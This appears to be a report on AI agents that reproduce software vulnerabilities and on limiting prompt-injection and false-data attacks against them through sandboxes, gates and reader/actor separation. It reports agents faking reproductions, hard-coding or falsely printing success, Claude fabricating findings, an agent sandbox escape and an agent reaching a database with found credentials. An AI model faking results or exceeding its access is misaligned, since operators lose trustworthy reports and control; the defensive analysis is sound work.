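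Reviewing agents read the logs after the building, reproduction and checking stages. Ullah and colleagues wrote the reviewers' instructions after seeing agents' mistakes in early trials. When a build failed, some agents made a mock-up of the software and used that instead. Others installed the newest version, which no longer had the flaw, or assumed, without checking, that a server had started.

CVE-GENIE attempted to reproduce 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, with up to three attempts at each, and succeeded with 428 (51%). The average cost was $2.77 per CVE, or about $5.40 per success if that average includes the failures. The system did best on software libraries (73%), which an agent can often install with one command. It reproduced 45% of flaws in web applications, which may need a database and several other services, and 18% of those in desktop programs. *LLM Agents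 for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) found a similar pattern in tests of three other agents on 80 web flaws.

A failed reproduction is weak evidence that a flaw is not real. CVE-GENIE had a limit of $5 and 45 minutes per CVE, and 198 of its failures came from exceeding one of these limits. It also ran on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which are now old. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that reproduced 83% of the flaws in one collection and 54% in another. CVE-GENIE reproduced 51%, but it was tested on different flaws, so the results are not directly comparable.

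### What the reviewers and the record contribute

Ullah and colleagues measured what each part of CVE-GENIE contributes by removing one part at a time and testing it on 15 CVEs that the full system had reproduced consistently. A single agent that did all the work reproduced none of them. Without the reviewing agents, the system reproduced only eight, and false reproductions rose by 47%. Seven is 47% of 15, so the other seven attempts probably passed the automatic check without reproducing the flaw. If so, the checking program alone was wrong about nearly half of these easy cases.

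The reviewers mostly helped with small faults. An agent that had built a mock-up often still had a mock-up after five rounds of criticism. The reviewers were also more likely to reject a good result than to accept a bad one. This bias is reasonable for a company that will act on the results, but it makes the system miss some real flaws.

The same 15 CVEs show how much the system depends on published information:

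| Information available | CVEs reproduced |
|---|---|
| Everything | 15 of 15 |
| No advisory or PoC | 11 of 15 |
| No patch | 10 of 15 |
| Description only | 9 of 15 |

The score of 15 in the top row results from how the researchers chose the CVEs, and the differences among the other rows are too small to rank the sources. Patches helped agents find the faulty code, while advisories often contained details needed to set up the software.

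The large test also suggests that a published PoC is useful but not essential. For the 25 most common types of flaw, CVE-GENIE reproduced 178 of 319 cases (56%) with a PoC and 117 of 271 (43%) without one. An agent can therefore check many claims without running a stranger's exploit. However, Ullah and colleagues only removed information and never replaced it with false information, so the results do not show how CVE-GENIE would handle an advisory that named the wrong component.

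### Comparing the affected and patched versions

CyberGym tests proofs of concept (PoCs) on both the vulnerable and the patched version of a program. A patch should remove the flaw and leave most other behaviour alone, so a PoC that depends on the flaw should stop working on the patched version. CVE-GENIE's published method does not include a run on the patched version, which is a serious omission because a script that crashes a program by misusing it may crash every version.

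The two runs have four possible outcomes.

| Affected version | Patched version | Most likely meaning | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The PoC is genuine | The update also fixed another flaw, which the PoC uses, or the patched copy does not run |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The result does not depend on the claimed flaw | The patch is incomplete |
| Fails | Fails | The PoC is fake or broken | The test copy has the wrong settings, or the check missed a real success |
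| Fails | Succeeds | Someone mixed up the versions or made another mistake in the test | The patch introduced a new flaw |

A PoC that works only on the affected version has usually triggered the claimed vulnerability. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined a run in which the model GLM-5.3 attempted all 1,507 CyberGym tasks. Its PoCs crashed only the affected version in 1,286 tasks, but in 89 of those (7%) the PoC appeared to use a different flaw from the intended one. This can happen when the patched version contains several fixes. A model made many of the judgements about which flaw was used, and nobody has independently checked them.

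Confusing the two flaws may not matter to a company deciding whether to upgrade, since the upgrade fixes both. It matters more to someone writing a detection rule, because the rule could target the wrong attack.

A PoC may also fail on the patched version because the patch broke the program. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) discusses this problem for patches written by a model. Its system applies the patch, checks that the PoC fails, then removes the patch and checks that the PoC works again. This confirms that the patch caused the failure, but a patch that broke the program would give the same result, so the tester also needs to check that the patched program still works normally.

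When a model writes both the PoC and the check, the PoC often passes on both the vulnerable and patched versions. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, re-examined 102 cases from a system that Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025) describe in *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*. Chen could compare versions for 30 cases that had shown some sign of success, and in 20 of them the same sign appeared on the patched version. Some scripts forced a crash themselves, with a comment that this was to "simulate" the vulnerability. In 58 of the 102 cases, the script named a different CVE from the one it was supposed to reproduce. These cases all come from one collection, so the rates may be different elsewhere.

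Double successes are sometimes valuable, though. Wang and colleagues found 759 PoCs that crashed patched programs in CyberGym. Investigating these crashes revealed 18 incomplete patches and nine of the previously unknown flaws that agents had found by accident. An agent would have missed these by dismissing every double success as a fake, but it would usually have been wrong to report one as an incomplete patch.

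**Failure on both versions** does not rule out a real flaw. In one of Chen's cases, the attack worked, but the checking script reported a failure because it looked for a file that the attack never created. If the agent in the Tarnbrook example gets this result, it should report that it could not reproduce the flaw, not that the staging server is safe.

If a PoC succeeds only on the patched version, the tester should check the setup before drawing any conclusion about the flaw. Ding and Wu group this outcome with other failures, without counting it separately, in the 72 tasks where GLM-5.3 did not crash the affected version or submitted no valid PoC.

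Chen also ran some of the scripts with harmless input. In seven of 19 cases, the scripts still reported success, so they were not detecting an attack. This check is especially useful in the first days after a disclosure, when there may be no patched version to test.

### How much a passed test should count

A passed test is more convincing if genuine PoCs usually pass and fake ones rarely do. Suppose 45% of candidate PoCs are genuine, roughly the share of GitHub repositories that VulnCheck accepted in 2026. If a check passes 80% of genuine PoCs and 5% of fakes (both invented rates), a PoC that passes has about a 93% chance of being genuine.

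Out of 2,000 candidates, 900 are genuine and 1,100 are fake. The check passes 720 of the genuine ones and 55 of the fakes, a total of 775. The probability that a PoC is genuine, given that it passed, is:

P(genuine | pass) = 720 / 775 ≈ 93%

Of the PoCs that fail the check, 180 are genuine and 1,045 are fake, so a PoC that fails still has about a 15% chance of being genuine. That chance may be too high to ignore if the server holds customer data.

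The probability also depends on what share of candidates are genuine before testing. If only 5% are, as might happen on the day a major flaw becomes public, passing the same test raises a candidate's probability of being genuine to only 46%.

Retries make a pass weaker evidence that a PoC is genuine. If an agent tries each PoC three times and keeps any success, about 14% of fakes will pass at least once, along with 99% of genuine PoCs, assuming the attempts are independent. A PoC that passes then has an 85% chance of being genuine, instead of 93% with a single attempt. CVE-GENIE also kept any success from up to three attempts. This is a sensible way to collect as many reproductions as possible, but it probably let in more false ones.

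An agent can learn very little from a poor check, such as looking for a script's built-in success message. In Chen's comparison, these messages appeared in six of the ten cases that passed the patched-version test and 11 of the 20 that did not. At those rates, 60% and 55%, a success message would raise the probability that a PoC is genuine only from 45% to 47%. The sample is small, however, and all 30 cases had already shown some sign of success.

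### Several write-ups with one origin

An agent might check whether sources agree instead of running a test. How much this helps depends on whether the sources reached their conclusions independently.

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the Tarnbrook flaw does or does not affect the default settings. It then finds a write-up that says it does. If such a write-up is three times as likely to appear when the claim is true, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Four write-ups by people who each tested the software would multiply the odds by 3 four times:

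3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, or about 99%

But if the other three authors copied the first, their write-ups would be about as likely to appear whether the claim was true or false. Each one would multiply the odds by roughly 1, leaving the probability at about 75%. If some authors check a claim before copying it, each copy might have a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false. Three copies would then raise the probability only to 81%.

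Some sources in CyberGym agree with each other but are wrong. Ding and Wu found 110 tasks in which the description and the patch pointed to the same flaw, but the original crash report showed a different one. The descriptions came from developers' notes on the patches, so a task with the wrong patch would get a matching wrong description, and an agent that compared the two would find no conflict. Of the 70 PoCs that passed the two-version test in these tasks, 28 appeared to use a different flaw from the one in the crash report.

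Asking one model twice has a similar weakness because, as Ding and Wu point out, it can make the same mistake both times. In their audit, a model assessed every task in two separate rounds, and its two answers matched for 1,400 tasks. Ding and Wu had people review 90 of those tasks without seeing the model's verdicts, and corrected two verdicts as a result.

Before counting a second source as confirmation, an agent needs to find out where that source got its information. A test on the real software is usually better evidence than another write-up, because what people write about the software doesn't change how it behaves. This advantage disappears if the agent builds the test application from the vulnerability's description, as the agents in Shaikh's FORGE did.

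### Malware and mismatched versions

A PoC can pass the two-version test and still be malicious, because the test measures only the effect on the target. A working exploit bundled with malware would succeed on the affected version and fail on the patched one, as a safe PoC would, and the malware could execute on each run. Some of the MUT-1244 repositories probably contained such exploits. Chen ran the scripts in isolated containers and did not study malware.

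An agent can avoid some of this danger by writing its own PoC from the patch. It may still have to install packages or run setup scripts that strangers wrote, so it needs isolation either way.

A test may also be correct but irrelevant to the company's system. If the agent reproduces the flaw in a fresh copy of Tarnbrook 4.1, it has shown only that this copy is vulnerable. The staging server might run 4.1 with the faulty feature turned off, or its supplier might have added the fix without changing the main version number. The test copy should therefore match the server's exact software and settings.

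*Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that leaves this comparison to fixed rules, which check that the deployed system's version, dependencies and settings match those the suspected flaw requires. This could prevent an agent from overlooking an inconvenient difference, as the CVE-GENIE agents did when they installed the wrong version. But if the rules take their version range from a faulty CVE record, they will repeat its error every time.

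### When an agent misreports its own success

Agents also get their own results wrong. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had three models write PoCs for 20 flaws in Java software. The instructions required a PoC to print a success message only after confirming that the attack had worked. In 116 of 338 runs, the PoC passed the system's initial checks, but only 65 of these reached the vulnerable code.

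Some of the other 51 hard-coded the expected result. Others recreated the flaw in their own code and attacked that, or used the software normally and counted the ordinary result as an exploit. At least one printed a success message even when its own check had failed. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, are no longer current, and newer ones may make these mistakes less often.

The same problem has appeared in a real attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

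Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic does not say what caused the false claims or how many there were, so readers cannot estimate an error rate from its account.

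A defender's agent that makes the same mistakes could send a company looking for a leak that never happened or, worse, report that it had fixed a server when it had not. Some claims, such as whether a password works, are easy to check, but others take longer. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. That review was long enough to try a password, but probably too short to find an invented detail in a long report.

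Some newer systems do not let an agent decide whether it has succeeded. In *Antiproof*, a separate program inspects the test system and accepts a result only if it demonstrates what an attacker could do. When creating security tests, *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats a reviewing agent's verdict as advice and leaves the final decision to fixed checks. Chen's results show that fixed checks can also be wrong, so someone has to test them on cases with known answers.

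A person also needs more than the agent's summary to judge a result. For the staging server, the agent should provide the unedited output from the affected and patched versions and a log of how it set them up. An engineer could then spot a mock-up or a wrong version, and a tool like CTF-Abacus could help find the step, if any, that exploited the flaw.

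## Limiting the damage a misled agent can do

Testing catches many false claims, but an agent will not test everything it reads, and some tests give wrong results. A careful operator assumes that false information will sometimes mislead the agent, and limits what the agent can do. Some limits are outside the agent, such as a sandbox or a person who approves risky commands. Others split the agent into two parts, so that the part that reads web pages cannot take actions. These limits make the agent slower or less useful, and they are better at containing the effects of a wrong conclusion than at preventing it.

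### How often injected instructions still work

Operators would need fewer limits if models reliably ignored hidden instructions. Gray Swan AI, which runs contests in attacking AI models, measured how well models do this in a public competition held with several AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models.

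Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing a bug, and let the attacker write part of something the agent would read. The attacker could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, the agent also had to keep the attack out of its final answer, so a user who read only that answer would not have noticed it.

Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's models also did better than most. At least one attempt succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Differences in general ability explained little of the variation between models, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

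The researchers call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely know so much about an agent's task. But the rates average weak attempts with strong ones, so an expert might do better. Persistence also pays, since successes rose roughly in step with attempts throughout the competition. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once:

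1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The researchers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks. Of these, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that models are improving. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may resist the same attacks even better. However, Friendly Fire, which used ordinary-looking documentation, worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Filters and special training add some protection, but attackers who adapt have broken many published defences. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that succeeded half the time against eight such defences.

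### Guardrails built for chatbots

Guardrails are filters and rules that limit a model's behaviour, and developers designed most of them for chatbots. In *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, T Y and Nath (2026) argue that these guardrails depend on four assumptions: a person is supervising, the exchange lasts one turn, the input is trustworthy and the output is only text. A security-testing agent can violate all four, because it may work alone through many steps, read pages that its target controls and turn its own output into commands.

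Permitted and forbidden commands can also look almost identical, a problem that T Y and Nath call policy proximity. Scanning the Tarnbrook staging server is legitimate, but scanning a stranger's machine may be a crime, and the two commands may differ only in the address. A filter that looks for harmful content would probably allow both or block both. If it checks each command separately, it can also miss harm from a series of innocent-looking steps. The model's tendency to refuse hacking tasks is little help either, because a testing agent has to attack something.

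T Y and Nath compared 20 testing agents and listed ambiguous commands, whose effect is unclear before they run, as a gap in every agent's execution safeguards. They worked from published descriptions and did not attack the agents, so their ratings show where safeguards seem to be missing, not how often attacks would work. They gave CAI the worst rating, which is meant for weaknesses with no reported mitigation, in all six categories. However, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning had published their four-layer defence for CAI in 2025.

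### Limits around the agent

Most safeguards apply at or just before the last step of the agent's loop, when it acts, so the agent can still be misled no matter how many its operator installs.

A disposable sandbox limits the damage from commands the agent runs. The operator creates a fresh virtual machine for each job and deletes it afterwards, so malware in a fake PoC can damage only that machine. One remaining risk is escape from the sandbox, which OpenAI's agents managed in July 2026. The other is that the agent's report, which has to leave the sandbox, can be wrong.

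A sandbox gives much less protection if it holds real passwords, because malware can steal them and an attacker can use them elsewhere. The agent should instead have a login created for the job that expires within hours and works only on the test machine. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an agent never have more access than its user, and less where possible. A misled agent can still do whatever the temporary login allows, and it may find other credentials as it works, as Mythos 5 did when it reached a security company's database.

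A list of permitted network destinations limits which pages the agent can retrieve and where the agent, or malware it has run, can send data. But a permitted site may serve several purposes. GitHub hosts both genuine advisories and fake exploits, and it also accepts uploads, so an attacker could use it to collect stolen files. A company can reduce this risk by giving agents read-only access to an internal copy of the packages and pages they need.

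An agent's planned actions need to be checked against its scope before they run. Telling the model to stay in scope is the simplest approach, but it may be unreliable. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a similar instruction, which told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation. The models judged 150 cases five times each and permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated a bare request to execute something as approval and permitted them all. The other two required confirmation even for legitimate deletions. The models often changed their verdicts when given the same case again.

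Jing's alternative is a gate, an ordinary program with a file of 17 rules, between the agent and the operating system. The agent can submit a form that names the operation and the exact files, so the gate does not have to interpret commands. Jing tested the design on 313 cases, including harmless tasks, dangerous operations and attempts to get around the rules. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent acted directly and 7.7% of the time with the full system, which includes a sandbox. The full system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Without the sandbox, attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time, so much of the protection depended on combining it with the gate.

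Jing simulated how the sandbox would behave for the full set of cases. Running 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox gave almost the same overall rate, but individual attacks often turned out differently. The 7.7% is therefore a rough measure of the design's strength, but the simulation doesn't reliably predict which attacks the sandbox stops.

A gate of this kind produces the same result for the same action, whichever model proposed it, but it does not assess whether a permitted action is sensible. If the rules allow the agent to upgrade Tarnbrook on the staging server, they also allow unnecessary upgrades.

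Human approval acts at the same point and suits irreversible actions, such as deleting records or publishing code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues share the AI Now Institute's worry about tired reviewers, so it makes sense to ask reviewers only about the few actions that matter. Reviewers may also rely on the agent's explanation, which can come from the same false page as its plan.

Approval has to cover exactly what will run. In an early version of Jing's system, an agent could get approval for one file and then replace it with another. A later version let an agent reuse an old approval. Running the benchmark exposed both faults, which design reviews had missed. Jing fixed them by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file and making it valid only once.

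Chu argues that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack at another, which supports using several safeguards together. Some safeguards can work without detecting attacks. Jing's sandbox, for example, confined attacks that the gate had let through, although the sandbox did not detect them either.

### Separating the reader from the actor

Even with all these limits in place, the same model still reads web pages and chooses actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six designs that change this. The designs follow, to different degrees, the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

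| Design | How it works | What bad text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, unless it is in the user's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of an action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for that document wrong |
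| Dual model | One model acts, and another, which has no tools, reads | Supply a false value |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted text | Supply a false value to the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes text, such as the user's request, once it has served its purpose | Influence the steps before the deletion |

In the dual-model design, suppose the acting model needs the number of the Tarnbrook version that fixed the flaw. It sends the reading model a request to extract the number from the advisory. Ordinary software stores the answer under a label, and the acting model receives only the label. An instruction hidden in the advisory therefore never reaches the model that could carry it out.

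*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) takes the idea further with a system called CaMeL. The acting model turns the user's request into a complete program before any model reads a web page. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from, and a set of rules limits where the value may go. The rules could allow a version number from a web page in a report but not in a command. They could also stop configuration files from being sent to any outside address.

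A page can still mislead such a system without containing any instructions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes "branch steering", in which planted content determines which path a legitimate plan takes. The Tarnbrook program might recommend an upgrade if the installed version is older than the fixed one. An advisory that listed the wrong fixed version would send it down the wrong path, even though every step was in the original plan.

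### What separation costs

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, measured both the protection that defenses provide and their drawbacks. They tested GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email and banking. Their attacks disguised false data as details that an agent normally trusts, such as the name of a message's sender.

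| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | False-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.5% | 49.1% |
| Progent, which applies rules to the use of tools | 81.4% | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 36.5% | 0% |

With no added defence, AgentDojo's existing injected instructions succeeded against GPT-5.2 only 0.2% of the time. The model had largely learned to ignore instructions in its data, but it still treated the data as true. With the two models separated but no tracking of values, false-data attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time. Strict tracking stopped all of these attacks, but the agent then completed fewer than half as many tasks as it had without a defence.

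*SecureClaw* (2026) found a similar loss of usefulness on AgentDojo, with ordinary injections as the attacks. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 but let a small share of attacks through. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that separation retained up to 57% of the performance of larger models.

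Some of the lost usefulness comes from having to plan everything in advance. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined runs of CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7, which had to write one complete, correct program for each task. The model usually retrieved the information but stopped before finishing the task. A system can therefore have a low attack rate because it does little. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds that the planner needs to know the format of each tool's output before seeing any. This format is fairly easy to document for a database such as the NVD, whose records have a fixed structure, but nobody can document the layout of an unfamiliar blog post in advance.

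Keeping the separation but turning off the rules can leave an agent exposed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL that way with the model MiMo-v2.5, and in one category 138 of 141 attacks succeeded. With the rules on, every attack failed, but the agent became far less useful. With the rules off, two attacks also got past the separation, both in a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The acting model had written a program to carry out whatever the file contained, so the file's author could again control the agent.

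Security work often requires an agent to act on what it reads, since advisories often contain instructions to follow. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 published defences and judged that 34 cannot support such tasks, though a few of these can with a person's help. In their own tests, defences that checked whether an action was permitted did little against false facts that distorted the agent's reasoning. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, but a permissions check could not judge facts even with a stronger model.

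*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise for long software tasks, where an agent has to keep revising its plan. One agent reads the untrusted text and may send a second agent a short hint before each step. The second agent acts on the hints without seeing the text. The paper reports that this design completes more tasks than stricter separation while still preventing injections.

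Its safety depends on the assumption that attackers need long passages to hijack a strong model and so cannot fit an attack into a short hint. That may be true of instructions, but a false version number would fit. In the software-repair tests, the acting agent also reads the code repository directly, because the design treats only the bug report as untrusted. Friendly Fire put its bait in the repository, so this design would not have kept it from the acting agent.

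### The staging server under these limits

For the Tarnbrook flaw, the company could make a disposable copy of the staging server and let the agent work only on that. If the real staging server shares a database with the live site, the copy needs its own database with invented records. The agent gets a temporary login for the copy, and the network allows connections only to an internal store of packages and advisories. A control outside the model enforces the agent's permitted scope. An engineer has to approve any change to the real staging server.

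If the agent runs a PoC that contains a password stealer, the stealer finds a login that gives access to nothing else, and it can't send that login to the attacker. If the agent obeys a hidden instruction in a write-up to send the configuration files to an outside address, the network blocks the transfer. The gate blocks any attempt to test the flaw on the live site. If an advisory's version range is too wide and the agent proposes an unnecessary upgrade, the engineer may notice, provided that the request includes the installed version and settings as well as the agent's conclusion.

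These safeguards don't catch false reassurance, because they respond to the agent's actions, and an agent that wrongly concludes the server is safe only reports that conclusion. They also miss an agent that follows a hidden instruction to record the server as already patched, because writing the report is part of its job. The company can require evidence for a "not affected" verdict, at least for severe flaws. A fixed script, rather than the agent, would collect the version and settings from the real server, and the agent would have to attach the results of its reproduction checks. The engineer could then check the verdict against this evidence.

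Testing on a copy of the server takes time, because somebody has to build the copy and keep it close enough to the real server for the results to apply. If the flaw is minor and the company can upgrade the affected library without risk, upgrading without investigating may be quicker.

### Getting new advisories to an isolated agent

The agent on the disposable copy cannot search the web, so it cannot look up a flaw that became public that morning, which may be the one the company is asking about. Laboratories that took their test agents offline have the same problem, but a company with a vulnerable server cannot accept a less realistic test.

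The simplest approach is to have the agent search stored copies of the CVE records, the NVD and GitHub's advisories, which the company downloads every few hours. Malware then has no outside connection to use, and the company keeps the exact text behind each decision in case an engineer needs to check it. However, the copies also contain any mistakes in the originals, and a vendor's correction arrives only with the next download. They also leave out the blogs where technical details often appear first.

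Another option is to let the agent read a few vetted sites directly, such as the websites of the company's own suppliers and CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered a similar restriction, under which a coding agent could use only trusted documentation and code when taking sensitive actions, and judged that it would significantly limit the agent's usefulness. In vulnerability research, the restriction would also leave gaps in coverage, since GitHub reviews only a small share of its advisories. A trustworthy publisher can also link to something dangerous, as Pandex found, so the agent should be able to read a vetted page but not to follow its links or install what it recommends.

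Separating retrieval from the work on the server keeps the open web available. A second agent, with a browser but no login and no connection to the server, reads what it can find about the flaw. It then fills in a form listing the product, the affected versions, the fixed version, any setting that has to be on, and the addresses of its sources. Ordinary software checks the form and rejects a version field that contains anything except a version number. The agent working on the server sees only the form.

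This resembles the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for a coding agent, in which one model reads the documentation and reduces it to a strictly formatted description, for example with names of no more than 30 characters. The acting agent doesn't get the explanations and examples, which is a serious loss if the flaw is complicated. The description can also contain a false version number, so the agent still has to test each field on the disposable copy.

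Stored copies are probably enough for older flaws, since there has been time for corrections, while separate retrieval is more useful in the first days after a disclosure. With either method, the company can limit the agent to a short list of fixes, such as installing a named version from the internal store or turning off a feature. If the advisory recommends anything else, such as pasting a command into a terminal, the agent can pass it to an engineer.
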